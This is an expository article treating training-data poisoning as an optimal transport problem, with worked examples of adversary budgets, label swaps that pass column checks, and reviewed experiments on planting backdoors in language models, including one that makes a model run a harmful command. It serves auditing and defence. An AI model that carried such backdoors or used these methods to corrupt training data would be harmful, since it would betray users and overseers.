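# Data poisoning as optimal transport: how far an adversary can shift a learner's estimate by rewriting training samples

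## Data poisoning and optimal transport: the basic ideas

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data from which a statistical method or machine-learning system learns. Optimal transport is the mathematical study of how to move mass from one arrangement to another with the least total effort, such as moving a heap of sand into a hole. Rewriting records in a data file can be treated as transport because it moves probability from the old values to the new ones. Limiting how much probability an attacker can move often limits how wrong the result can become, and optimal transport gives a way to calculate that limit on the error.

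Suppose a file holds five recorded values, 2, 4, 4, 6 and 9, whose mean is 5. Before the analyst opens it, an intruder changes one of the 4s to a 6 and the 9 to a 12, leaving no trace. The analyst calculates the mean correctly from the altered data and gets 6, an error of 1. How large the error can be depends on what changes the intruder is able to make. An intruder who could set even one record to any value could produce any mean.

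The five values are the training data, the examples a procedure learns from, and each one is a sample. The procedure (here, adding the values and dividing by five) is the learner, and its output is the estimate. An estimate can be a single number, the slope of a fitted line or a whole neural network. The shift is the difference between the estimates from the poisoned data and the clean data.

### What counts as poisoning

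The US standards agency, NIST (2025), defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. An adversary might also delete samples. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2021) defines all three powers exactly, in terms of a share η of the data. From a file of n samples, a deleting adversary may remove up to ηn, and a rewriting adversary may change up to ηn into anything. An adding adversary may insert up to ηn/(1 − η) new samples, so that the insertions make up at most a share η of the final file.

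With five records and η at one fifth, each of these adversaries is limited to one record. The adding adversary's allowance is 1.25, which rounds down to 1. One insertion makes up a sixth of the new file, but two would make up more than a quarter, which exceeds η. The rewriting adversary can do more with its one record than the others, because rewriting a record amounts to deleting it and adding another in its place.

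The term "data poisoning" is used inconsistently, which makes claims about it harder to check. Blanc and colleagues note that people in security and machine learning commonly use it to mean adding samples, while NIST's definition also includes modifying them. A guarantee against 5% of added samples does not by itself cover 5% of rewritten ones. Rewriting fits optimal transport most directly because the number of records stays the same, so all the mass that leaves an old value has to arrive at a new one.

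Poisoning happens at training time. NIST separates it from attacks on a finished model, the best known of which is evasion, where the attacker alters the model's input. For example, a spammer who rewords a message until it gets past a spam filter is carrying out a test-time attack, which doesn't change the filter. If the spammer instead corrupts the filter's training messages, the filter itself changes and may misjudge mail that the spammer never touched.

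### A file as a distribution of mass

To apply optimal transport, we first treat the file as a probability distribution rather than a list. The empirical distribution gives each of the n observed samples probability 1/n. For the clean file, it puts 1/5 on the value 2, 2/5 on 4 (which occurs twice), 1/5 on 6 and 1/5 on 9. It discards the order of the records but keeps everything needed to compute estimates that don't depend on order, such as a mean, a median or an ordinary regression slope.

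The second step is optimal transport. *Decision Making and Inference Under Model Misspecification*, a set of lecture slides by Blanchet, introduces it with the problem of carrying a pile of sand to a sinkhole with the least effort. In the original version, posed by the eighteenth-century French mathematician Gaspard Monge, all the sand at one spot had to go to one destination. That rule makes the problem very hard to work with, and Blanchet notes that it saw little progress for about 160 years. The rule can even leave the problem without a solution, since sand piled at a single spot cannot fill two separate holes if it must all go to one place. Leonid Kantorovich, a Soviet mathematician working on economic planning, dropped the rule and let the mass at one spot split and travel to several places.

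A transport plan, also called a coupling, is then just a table of how much mass goes from where to where. Here is the intruder's plan for the five records, with original values down the side and altered values across the top:

| Original value | to 2 | to 4 | to 6 | to 12 | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/5 |
| 4 | 0 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 0 | 2/5 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1/5 | 0 | 1/5 |
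| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Column sum | 1/5 | 1/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 1 |

The row sums recover the clean file, and the column sums recover the poisoned one. These sums are called marginals because they sit in the margins of the table. The first marginal is the distribution of the original values alone, and the second is the distribution of the altered values alone. The whole table is a joint distribution over pairs (original, altered). The same definition applies to continuous data, with integrals in place of sums.

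Now attach a price to each move. Let c(x, y) be the cost of moving one unit of mass from x to y, and write π(x, y) for the entry in the table. The total cost of the plan is

Σ c(x, y) · π(x, y), summed over all pairs.

If the cost of moving a unit of mass is the distance it moves, the intruder's plan has a cost of 2 × 1/5 for the altered 4 plus 3 × 1/5 for the altered 9, a total of 1. Other plans have the same marginals. For example, the intruder could have changed a 4 to 12 and the 9 to 6, leaving the same five numbers in the file at a cost of (8 + 3)/5 = 2.2. The optimal transport cost between two distributions is the least total cost over all plans that have those distributions as marginals. Peyré (2025), in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*, shows that for numbers on a line, when the cost is a convex function of the displacement, sorting both lists and pairing them in order gives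 an optimal plan. Sorting gives the first plan here, so the least cost is 1.

That minimum is useful to an auditor who has recovered both files but may not know which old record became which new one. It is the least tampering that could account for the difference between the files, whatever the intruder actually did.

### Two ways to price a change

Total variation distance is the optimal transport cost when changing a value costs 1, however large the change, and leaving it alone costs nothing. The minimum cost is then the smallest share of mass that must move, which is 2/5 for the two files. Blanc and colleagues give an equivalent definition that doesn't use a transport plan: the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of values. The set {4, 9} attains this maximum, with probability 3/5 in the clean file and 1/5 in the poisoned one,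 a difference of 2/5. Total variation ignores how far values move, so it would still be 2/5 if the intruder had typed 12,000 instead of 12.

Wasserstein distance does take account of it. Choose a power p of at least 1, let the cost of a move be the distance raised to that power, find the least total cost, and take the p-th root:

Wₚ = (least value of Σ |x − y|ᵖ · π(x, y))^(1/p).

With p = 1, this is the average distance the mass has to travel, which is 1 in the example. With p = 2, long moves weigh more heavily. The average squared distance is (2² + 3²)/5 = 2.6, and its square root is about 1.61.

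These distances limit how far the mean can move. The difference between the two means is the average of y − x over the plan, and an average of signed moves cannot exceed the average of their lengths. From this Peyré derives that the gap between the means is never larger than Wₚ, for any p. In the example, the gap and W₁ are both 1 because both edits went upwards and did not cancel. For p = 2, Peyré shows that the squared distance is exactly the squared gap between the means plus the squared distance between the two data sets after each has been centred on its own mean. In the example this gives 2.6 = 1 + 1.6, where the 1 comes from the shift in the mean and the 1.6 from the change in the shape of the data.

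No such bound holds for total variation, because a tiny share of the mass can move any distance. The right measure depends on what the adversary can do. Total variation suits an adversary who can reach only a few records but can change them to anything, while a Wasserstein distance better suits one who can alter many readings slightly.

### How poisoning changes the transport question

Up to here both files were known. An auditor asking what could happen has only one of them, and this turns the problem around.

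In the classical problem both marginals are fixed, and the unknown is the cheapest plan between them. In poisoning only the first marginal is fixed, because the clean data are what they are and no more mass can leave a value than sits there. The cost no longer needs minimising. It has a cap, the budget, and the adversary spends up to the cap in whatever way moves the estimate furthest. The second marginal, the poisoned data, is what the adversary chooses. Write P for the clean empirical distribution, Q for the poisoned one, T for the learner's rule that turns a distribution into an estimate, and ε for the budget. The problem is then to

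maximise |T(Q) − T(P)| over all plans with first marginal P, second marginal Q and total cost at most ε.

The classical problem still determines what the adversary can do, because a poisoned distribution Q is within reach exactly when the least cost of getting from P to Q is no more than ε. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, define one of their adversaries this way. It may replace the clean distribution with any other for which some coupling keeps the average cost under a cap. The same interpretation appears in work without an adversary. *Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making* (2026) interprets the radius of a Wasserstein neighbourhood around the empirical distribution as a transportation budget. *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*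 (2026) calculates how far a mean can shift inside such a neighbourhood, to guard against external data that differ from a study's own.

The difficulty of the new problem depends on the learner. The classical problem is a linear programme, meaning that its cost and constraints are linear in the entries of the table, and standard software solves it. If the estimate is a mean, the poisoning problem is also linear, because the mean of Q is a weighted sum of those entries. A median is not linear in the entries, and a fitted model generally isn't either, so the maximisation can be much harder than classical transport.

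A transport plan may split a record, sending half its mass one way and half another, but an intruder can't split a line in a real file. When both files are known and have the same number of equally weighted records, this difference doesn't matter, since (as Peyré shows) some optimal plan moves every record whole. It can matter when Q is free. With five records and a total variation budget of 3/10, a plan can move one and a half records' worth of mass, whereas an intruder could rewrite only one record. The transport answer may therefore overstate the possible shift but never understates it, so a defender can use it as an upper bound.

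### Where the pieces came from

This view of poisoning has no single founding paper. Its oldest part is robust statistics, the study of estimates that remain reliable when some of the data are bad. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces a line from Peter Huber's 1964 model, in which an arbitrary distribution contaminates the true one, through neighbourhoods defined by total variation in 1988 to neighbourhoods defined by Wasserstein distance in the 2020s. Distributionally robust optimisation is the search for decisions that do best under the worst distribution in such a neighbourhood. The mathematics is very close to that of poisoning, but in distributionally robust optimisation the decision comes first and the worst distribution is chosen in response, whereas a poisoner alters the data before the learner fits its estimate.

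Security researchers came to the problem by studying attacks. According to NIST, the first poisoning attacks targeted software that generates signatures for detecting computer worms, in 2006, and spam filters, in 2008. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, gave a general formulation of such attacks as a two-level optimisation problem. The attacker chooses a training set, knowing that the learner will fit its model to it, and weighs how close the resulting model comes to the attacker's goal against the effort of the changes. Mei and Zhu allowed for both a cap on the number of changed items and an effort term that grows with the size of the changes, so their formulation already included both ways of measuring a change, though it didn't mention transport. They assumed that the attacker knows the learning algorithm completely,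 which they called a strong assumption, but it is a natural one for an auditor who wants the worst case.

Optimal transport entered the study of adversaries mainly through test-time attacks. In *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) considered a classifier that must tell two equally common classes apart while an adversary alters each input within some limit. If the adversary can turn two examples, one from each class, into the same input, no classifier can get both right. Such a pair is given a transport cost of 0, and every other pair a cost of 1. If C is the minimum cost of transporting one class onto the other, the smallest error that any classifier can achieve is (1 − C)/2. At C = 1 perfect classification is possible in principle, at C = 0.8 at least 10% of answers must be wrong, and at C = 0 the best classifier does no better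 than a coin toss. On standard image collections, Bhagoji and colleagues found that the gap between this minimum error and the error of the best robustly trained networks widened as the adversary was allowed to make larger changes.

That is still a classical transport problem, with the two classes as its fixed marginals. In *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, Pydi and Jog (2019) gave a simpler proof of a similar result. They also studied an adversary closer to the poisoner, which may replace the data distribution with any other within a given Wasserstein distance. They proved that this adversary is at least as strong as one that may move every point by at most the same distance, because a cap on the average distance lets it leave most points alone and move a few a long way. More recent work in this line includes *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025)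 and *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026).

Even Pydi and Jog's stronger adversary changes only the inputs to a fixed classifier. In poisoning, the classifier changes too, because the learner computes it from the altered data, so a bound on the error of a fixed model does not automatically apply. *Regularization Helps with Mitigating Poisoning Attacks* (2020) was an early attempt to use the Wasserstein distance against training-time attacks. It treats the training set as a mixture of correct samples and malicious ones that an adversary has inserted, and uses distributionally robust training to defend against them.

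## Describing the adversary: costs of changes and fixed marginals

To calculate a worst case, an auditor must state exactly what the adversary can do. The adversary might be an intruder who can retype two records, a clerk who can only mislabel them, or a faulty sensor that adds a little to every reading. The sensor is an adversary in the broad sense used in *Statistical Estimation Under Distribution Shift* (Chao and Dobriban, 2023), which covers changes with natural causes. Blanc and Valiant describe all these kinds of adversary in the same way, by assigning a cost to every possible change.

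### A price for every change

The function ρ(x, y) is the cost of changing a record x into y. Costs are never negative, and leaving a record alone costs nothing, so ρ(x, x) = 0. An infinite cost means that the adversary can't make that change. The cost ρ(x, y) can differ from ρ(y, x), which matters because deleting a record and inventing one are different abilities.

Let S₁, …, Sₙ be the clean records and S′₁, …, S′ₙ the altered ones. The adversary may produce any file that satisfies

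(1/n) · Σ ρ(Sᵢ, S′ᵢ) ≤ 1.

The budget is always 1, so the costs determine the adversary's strength, and halving every cost lets it make twice as many changes. A cost of 1/η per changed record with a budget of 1 is equivalent to a cost of 1 with a budget of η, since multiplying both sides of the constraint by η turns the first into the second. In the earlier framework of Blanc and colleagues, the budget was a separate number and the cost applied to a pair of distributions. Assigning costs to changes in individual records instead makes this a transport problem.

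The same rule has a version for distributions. The adversary may replace a clean distribution D with any D′ for which some coupling of x from D and x′ from D′ satisfies

E[ρ(x, x′)] ≤ 1,

where E denotes the average over the coupled pairs. That average is the total cost of a transport plan, so D′ is again within reach when the cheapest plan costs no more than the budget. This assumes that a cheapest plan exists, rather than an endless series of ever cheaper ones. Galichon and Henry (2026), in *An econometrician's guide to optimal transport*, give a sufficient condition. For prices that are never negative, it is enough that the cost function be lower semicontinuous, meaning that a price may drop suddenly at a point but may not jump up there. A flat charge for any change, however small, passes this test, because the price drops to zero only where the change disappears.

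The budget for a file is also a transport constraint. Sending mass 1/n from each Sᵢ to S′ᵢ is a plan whose cost is the left-hand side of the first inequality. The converse also holds, though the rows may be reordered, because an optimal plan need not split equally weighted records. Order makes no difference to most learners, but Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021) note in *Better Safe Than Sorry* that an attacker may exploit it if a learner treats its training examples as a sequence, and that a description in terms of distributions misses this.

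The two versions differ when D is the population from which the sample will come, because the adversary must then choose its changes before seeing the sample, and its budget limits the number of altered records in the sample only on average. If it replaces a tenth of the population, a sample of 100 will contain ten altered records on average, but about a fifth of such samples will contain 13 or more. Blanc and Valiant prove that the two adversaries are nevertheless equivalent, up to a polynomial increase in the sample size.

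### Common adversaries as price lists

The first four rows below follow Blanc and Valiant, and the last two extend the scheme to distances. The symbol ∅ stands for a blank entry.

| What the adversary does | Price of each change |
|---|---|
| Rewrites up to a share η of the records | 1/η for any change |
| Changes up to a share η of the labels | 1/η for a new label, infinite for a new input |
| Deletes up to a share η of the records | 1/η for turning a record into ∅, infinite for anything else |
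| Adds records | 0 for filling a blank, infinite for changing a real record |
| Moves records by an average distance of at most δ | distance moved, divided by δ |
| Moves every record by at most δ | 0 up to distance δ, infinite beyond it |

Each rewritten record has a cost of 1/η, so rewriting k of the n records has an average cost of k/(nη), which stays within the budget of 1 as long as k is at most ηn. With five records and η = 2/5, each change has a cost of 2.5, and two changes use up the budget exactly: (2.5 + 2.5)/5 = 1. Statisticians call this strong contamination, and learning theorists call it nasty noise. For distributions, the constraint becomes a cap of η on the total variation distance. *Wasserstein Filtering* (2026) therefore uses "total variation contamination" for an adversary who inspects a data set and modifies up to a given share of it.

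A cost function does not describe what the adversary knows or wants. In *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025), the adversary may also modify a share η of the sample, but it first sees the label the learner will have to predict, and it needs to make only that prediction wrong.

**Changing labels.** Here a record is a pair (a, b), with an input a and a label b. Assigning infinite cost to input changes rules them out, because a plan that alters even one input has infinite average cost. With yes-or-no labels, the only possible change is a flip, and η describes the adversary's power well. With numerical labels it doesn't, because a fixed cost per change doesn't limit the size of the change, and one extreme label can shift a regression slope arbitrarily far. *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026) limits the size instead. Its attacker starts from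 real data points and may perturb their numerical labels within a total budget.

Transport preserves total mass, so the mass of a deleted record has to go somewhere. Blanc and Valiant send it to the blank ∅, which the learner ignores. If an adversary deletes one record out of five, 1/5 of the mass moves to ∅ and 4/5 stays on non-blank values. The learner sees four records and gives each a weight of 1/4.

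**Adding.** An adversary who adds records needs blanks in the clean file. For example, if a file has four real records and one empty slot, a share η = 1/5 of the mass starts on ∅. Filling the slot has zero cost, and changing a real record is impossible. The first marginal limits this adversary by fixing how much blank mass there is to fill. The costs alone set no limit, since every change the adversary can make has zero cost. In Blanc and Valiant's version for random samples, the number of blanks varies from sample to sample, but they show that this makes little difference because the number stays close to ηn. An auditor with an actual file can use the exact number of slots.

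When the cost of a change is based on how far it moves a record, dividing each distance by δ turns the budget into a cap of δ on the average distance moved, which is the constraint W₁ ≤ δ. Chao and Dobriban contrast this distance budget, which limits the expected size of the difference between a record and its original, with a count budget, which limits the probability that the two differ at all. Their example is a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, where differences in imaging technique shift every observation a little without creating outliers.

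A distance budget has units, unlike a count budget. As Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt (2019) note in *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics*, a W₁ budget is measured in the same units as the data, so a budget of 0.1 allows more movement in metres than in feet. If the columns have different units, someone has to choose how many dollars of income count as much as a year of age, and that choice changes the worst case.

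A real file can have a few records replaced outright and small errors in the rest. Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2024), in *Robust Distribution Learning with Local and Global Adversarial Corruptions*, study an adversary that may change a share η of the samples arbitrarily and move the others by an average distance of at most δ. A single cost function can approximate these two limits but not reproduce them exactly. Let the cost of a change be the smaller of distance/δ and 1/η. The adversary can produce any file whose average cost is at most 1, and no file it produces has an average cost above 2, because each kind of change contributes at most 1. An auditor who doubles the budget from 1 to 2 therefore gets a safe upper bound on what this adversary can do.

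### An average budget or a cap on every sample

Suppose a file holds 100 readings and δ is 0.1. If the budget caps the change to each sample, no reading can move by more than 0.1. If it limits only the average distance, the adversary can leave 99 readings alone and move the last one by up to 10. If it limits the Wasserstein distance with p = 2, the adversary can move a single reading by up to 1, since the square root of 1²/100 is 0.1. In general, the adversary can move one of n readings by up to δ times n^(1/p) if the others stay fixed, and this limit shrinks towards δ as p grows.

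A cap on how far each sample can move is a bound on W∞, the limit of Wₚ as p grows. W∞ is the greatest distance any mass travels under the transport plan that minimizes this distance. Pydi and Jog note that Wₚ never falls as p rises, so a dataset that is within a cap of δ is also within every average budget of δ.

How much this matters depends on the estimate. Under any of these budgets, the adversary can shift the mean of the 100 readings by 0.1 by moving every reading by 0.1. With p = 1, moving a single reading by 10 has the same effect. The largest reading can rise by 10 with p = 1, by 1 with p = 2 and by only 0.1 under the cap. So a guarantee proved for a cap on every sample may fail badly against an average budget of the same size.

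Caps are common in work on test-time attacks. Pydi and Jog proved that, for a fixed classifier, a capped adversary does exactly as much damage as one that can replace each class's input distribution with any distribution within W∞ distance δ of it. *Adversarial flows* (2024) defines a transport distance that behaves like W∞ on the inputs and becomes infinite if any label changes. It uses this distance to express adversarial training (training a model on worst-case versions of its inputs) as distributionally robust optimisation.

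Tao and colleagues applied the cap to training data. Their transport cost is the distance between the old and new inputs, or infinite if the label changes. The attacker picks any training distribution within W∞ distance ε of the clean one, and the learner fits a classifier to it. The attacker tries to maximize that classifier's error on clean data. Since every label remains correct, an expert who rechecks the labels will find nothing wrong.

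A small cap on each change can still allow a large shift if the changes add up. Tao and colleagues analyse a simple model with two equally common classes, labelled +1 and −1. One measurement is informative, with an average equal to the label. Many others are weak, with averages of only 0.01 times the label in their numerical example. Every measurement has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Changing each measurement by at most 0.02 is enough to reverse the sign of every weak average. With 10,000 weak measurements, the best classifier for the altered data is right only 50% of the time on clean data, compared with about 92% for the best classifier for the clean data.

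The cap of 0.02 in this model applies to each measurement separately. Shifting all 10,000 measurements by 0.02 moves each record a straight-line distance of 0.02 × √10,000 = 2, which equals the gap between the two classes on the informative measurement. Because the same change is small per measurement but large in straight-line distance, a claim about a cap has to specify which distance it uses.

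### What each marginal constraint takes from the adversary

Each move has its own cost, but marginal constraints apply to totals. The first marginal is always fixed. In the earlier file 2, 4, 4, 6, 9, if the software rejects any value above 10, the single change that raises the mean most is 2 to 10, which adds 8/5. There is only one 2, so the next change has to start from a 4 and adds only 6/5. A calculation that ignored the first marginal would count the same 2 repeatedly and overstate the shift for any budget above one record.

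Constraints on the second marginal limit what the poisoned file can look like. They usually exist because someone else has information to compare the file with.

If a trusted copy of the inputs shows which input belongs to which record, changing an input has infinite cost. If the copy only lists the values in each column, the constraint is weaker. The adversary could then attach one person's age to another person's income, and both columns would still match the copy.

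Class proportions can also be fixed. Pydi and Jog's adversaries move inputs only within a class, so every record keeps its label and the proportions stay the same. A check that only counts labels is weaker, but it still forces the changes to balance. For every spam message that the intruder relabels as legitimate, a legitimate one has to be relabelled as spam. With a budget of ten label changes, the intruder can make at most five in each direction. The estimated proportion of spam would not change, but the rule that the filter learns for recognising spam still could.

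The last kind of constraint is a published summary statistic, such as a total or an average. It requires the average of some function of the altered values to equal a known figure. This condition is linear in the transport plan, so it is easy to add to the calculation. How much it limits the intruder depends on the estimate. Suppose the mean of the five records, 5, is public. The intruder can still change one 4 to 3 and the other to 5, which leaves the mean at 5 but moves the median from 4 to 5. A published mean fixes the average of only one function of a column, whereas fixing the whole marginal amounts to fixing the average of every function of that column, as one of Galichon and Henry's characterisations of a coupling shows.

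Every constraint removes some of the transport plans available to the adversary, so adding one can never increase the largest possible shift. But a constraint only removes plans if the adversary can't alter it. A control total stored in the same file as the samples doesn't restrict an intruder who can rewrite both.

### When both columns stay the same

The auditor now has trusted copies of all the inputs and all the labels, each sorted by size, but no record of which label went with which input. The clean file has four points on a straight line, and the intruder swaps the labels of the first and the last.

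| Input | Clean label | Altered label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 |

The two columns hold the same values as before, so their means, ranges and histograms all match the trusted copies. But the slope of the least-squares line has changed from 1 to −0.8, and a perfect positive relationship now looks like a strong negative one.

The formula for the slope shows why the checks missed this. With ā and b̄ for the average input and label,

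slope = (Σ ab − n · ā · b̄) / Σ (a − ā)².

Every part of the slope formula except Σ ab can be calculated from one column at a time. In this file both averages are 2.5 and the denominator is 5, so the slope is (Σ ab − 25)/5. The sum of the products is 30 in the clean file and 21 after the swap. Checks on individual columns fix every other part of the formula but not this sum, which depends on how the values in the two columns are paired.

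That pairing is also a coupling, but it joins inputs to labels within a single file, whereas the adversary's plan joins original records to altered ones. Both of its marginals are known, so finding the largest and smallest possible Σ ab is a classical transport problem. Galichon and Henry connect transport on a line with the rearrangement inequalities, which show that the sum is largest when both columns are in the same order and smallest when they are in opposite orders. Splitting records would again gain nothing, as *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) proves for equally weighted points, so an intruder can reach either extreme in a real file just by reassigning labels.

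The clean file already has the most positive coupling, with a slope of 1. Reversing all the labels gives a sum of 4 + 6 + 6 + 4 = 20 and a slope of −1. So if each column keeps the same values, the slope must lie between −1 and 1, and the single swap covers nine-tenths of that range.

The two limits need not be symmetrical. In a group of four patients, for example, one took a drug and one fell ill. The slope, here the difference in illness rates between those who took the drug and those who did not, is 1 if they are the same patient and −1/3 if they are different patients. Over all possible pairings of two columns, the slope averages zero, so unless one of the columns is constant, some pairings give a positive slope and others a negative one. The limits therefore lie on opposite sides of zero, and checks on single columns cannot establish even the direction of a relationship.

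They do rule out unlimited shifts. Without a check on the labels, the intruder could get any slope by editing the last label alone, since each unit added to it raises the slope by 0.3. With the check, the slope cannot leave the range between the extreme couplings. That range may be far too wide to be reassuring, but a count budget can narrow it. Swapping the labels of two records changes the slope by

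−(difference between their inputs) × (difference between their labels) / Σ (a − ā)².

For the four points this is −9/5, the drop from 1 to −0.8. On a longer line of 100 points, from (1, 1) to (100, 100), swapping the first and last labels lowers the slope by only about 0.12. This is the largest shift possible when the adversary can change only two records and must keep the same values in each column. Without the column checks, a single extreme label could shift the slope by any amount, and without the two-record limit, the slope could fall to −1.

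Checking the data against a trusted value of Σ ab would protect this slope, since that sum depends directly on the pairing. Other learners can depend on combinations of three or more columns. For example, suppose four records cover all four combinations of two yes-or-no inputs, and the label is "yes" when exactly one input is "yes". If an adversary reverses every label, each column still has two of each answer, and any two columns still show each of their four combinations once, so checks on every pair of columns would pass. A decision tree deep enough to use both inputs would learn the opposite rule. An ordinary linear regression on the two inputs would not change, because its coefficients depend only on the averages of single columns and the products of pairs.

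## Setting the budget: a share of the data or a number of samples

The cost function determines which changes an adversary can make, and the budget determines how many. An auditor should base the budget on the samples someone could actually reach, because a conventional figure such as 1% may be far too high or far too low, depending on the data set.

### From access to a budget

For each data source, the auditor needs to estimate what share of the data it supplies, what fraction of that share an outsider could edit, and what fraction of those edits would survive the checks. Multiplying the three figures for each source, then summing the products over every source the same adversary could reach, gives a count budget η.

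*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate by Nicholas Carlini and others that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia. That would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a public collection of text for training language models, which implies that Wikipedia supplies roughly 4% of Dolma. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), about $60 is enough to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images.

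A list of who owns each source can miss people who can write to it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines text that outsiders place on web pages they don't own or operate. This text enters the training data if it survives crawling and filtering. Developers also often get data for fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model to a task) from outside contractors, as Souly and colleagues point out. A contractor's permissions affect the cost function as well as the budget, since someone who only ranks a model's answers can flip preference labels but can't write new text.

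A filter reduces the budget only if something also limits how much the adversary can submit. A filter that catches 90% of bad documents cuts 2,500 submissions to 250, but an attacker who can post for free will post ten times as many.

Checks that limit the size of a change give a distance budget. Suppose a contractor can alter readings from 20 of 200 weather stations, and the software rejects any temperature more than 3 degrees from an independent forecast. A true reading could be 3 degrees below the forecast and the altered one 3 degrees above it, so the check allows changes of up to 6 degrees. Since only a tenth of the stations can be altered, the average distance moved across all 200 is at most 0.6 degrees.

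### What dividing by the total hides

Optimal transport sets the total mass to 1, so altering k of n samples moves a mass of k/n. The auditor can state either the number or the share for a single file, but the choice matters when someone applies the result to a file of a different size, because 250 samples are 25% of a file of 1,000 and 0.025% of a file of a million.

For a mean, the right measure is the share of records altered. If no record can move by more than R, altering k of n records shifts the mean by at most kR/n, so adding clean data until n is ten times larger, with k fixed, cuts this limit to a tenth. Language models can also be given backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears in its input. Several experiments have found that more clean data does not dilute this kind of poison in the same way, although many people expected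 it to.

### Experiments in which the number mattered

Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). At the standard amount of training data, this was 0.0035% of the text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

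Model size and data size rose together in that comparison, so larger models' ability to learn from fewer examples may have hidden some of the dilution by clean data. To separate the two, Souly and colleagues also trained their two smaller model sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and the number of poisoned documents still predicted whether the attack succeeded. In their fine-tuning experiments, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how often an attack with a given number of poisoned examples succeeded.

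Poisoning a large share of the data doesn't make up for having few poisoned examples, either. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times, varying the numbers of clean and poisoned examples separately. They counted a backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that level, even when almost half of the data was poisoned.

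The number of poisoned documents needed depends on the behaviour, and 250 is not a general threshold. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more demanding backdoor. The model had to run a harmful command on a user's computer, and the backdoor had to survive all the clean training that turns a raw language model into a working assistant. Souly and colleagues had not tested survival through such training. Hu and colleagues poisoned roughly half a million documents, or 0.1% of a text collection of 100 billion tokens, and trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

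With a trigger that can occur naturally in a user's request, the attack succeeded on 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7% of requests, from the smallest model to the largest. A request counted as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command. With a single attempt, the largest model's rate was 50.9%. With a rare string as the trigger, the largest model's rates were 10.5% for 32 attempts and 1.8% for one. In smaller tests, 250 documents produced no successes at any model size.

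These results don't settle whether the number or the share of poisoned documents governs this backdoor. Both were the same for every model in the main experiment, so the rise in success came from model size. In some further runs, the number was fixed at 50,000 documents with the rare trigger, but larger models trained on more text, so the share fell. The success rates over 32 attempts were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% from the smallest model to the largest, which matches neither the constant number nor the falling share. Each rate came from a single training run, whereas three runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the natural trigger in the main experiment had success rates ranging from 24% to 84%.

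Clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 poisoned examples meant to make it answer in German whenever a certain name appeared. These examples alone had no effect. With 100,000 clean examples of the same kind added, the model answered in German on 72% of prompts with the name and on none of the others. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the contrast with clean examples helps the model link the behaviour to the name rather than to the task in general. A minimum number of poisoned examples was still necessary.

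With the total held at 30,000 examples, the attack's success rate peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the data was poisoned and fell to zero when all of it was. An adversary who may alter everything can still choose to alter only 30%, so the largest possible shift never falls as the budget grows. But an experiment that always uses the whole budget can badly underestimate that shift.

### Experiments in which the share mattered

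Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, found the opposite pattern for a behaviour without a trigger. They fine-tuned a model on answers that gave it a hidden preference, in this test for Catholicism. With 40% of the data poisoned, 2,000 poisoned answers out of 5,000 were as effective as 4,000 out of 10,000. This comparison covers only a twofold difference in size, far less than the range in Souly and colleagues' experiments. The choice of samples also mattered. One set of 5,000 poisoned answers produced the preference in more than 50% of tests, while another set of the same size, with answers to a different kind of question, produced it in fewer than 20%.

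The poisoned share also predicts general damage to a model. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained language models on text with different poisoned shares η and compared them with matching clean models. They measured perplexity on clean text, which is higher when a model predicts the text less well. The relative increase in perplexity over the clean models was approximately C·ηᵃ, where C and a are fitted constants and a is not a whole number.

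A simple argument gives a = 2. The best clean model minimizes the error, so moving its parameters slightly in any direction raises the error very little. If the poison moves the parameters in proportion to η, and the error changes smoothly, the damage grows as η², and halving the poisoned share cuts the damage to a quarter. Halder and colleagues prove this and also show how data in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the information can lead to other exponents. In their experiments, both C and a changed with model size and training length, so a curve fitted to a small model may not hold for a large one.

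### A small share of everything can be a large share of something

These findings are easier to reconcile if we compare the poison only with the clean data relevant to the same input. *Nightshade* (2023) makes this argument about image generators. A generator's training set may hold hundreds of millions of pictures but relatively few of any one concept, and an attacker only has to outweigh those few and the pictures of related concepts.

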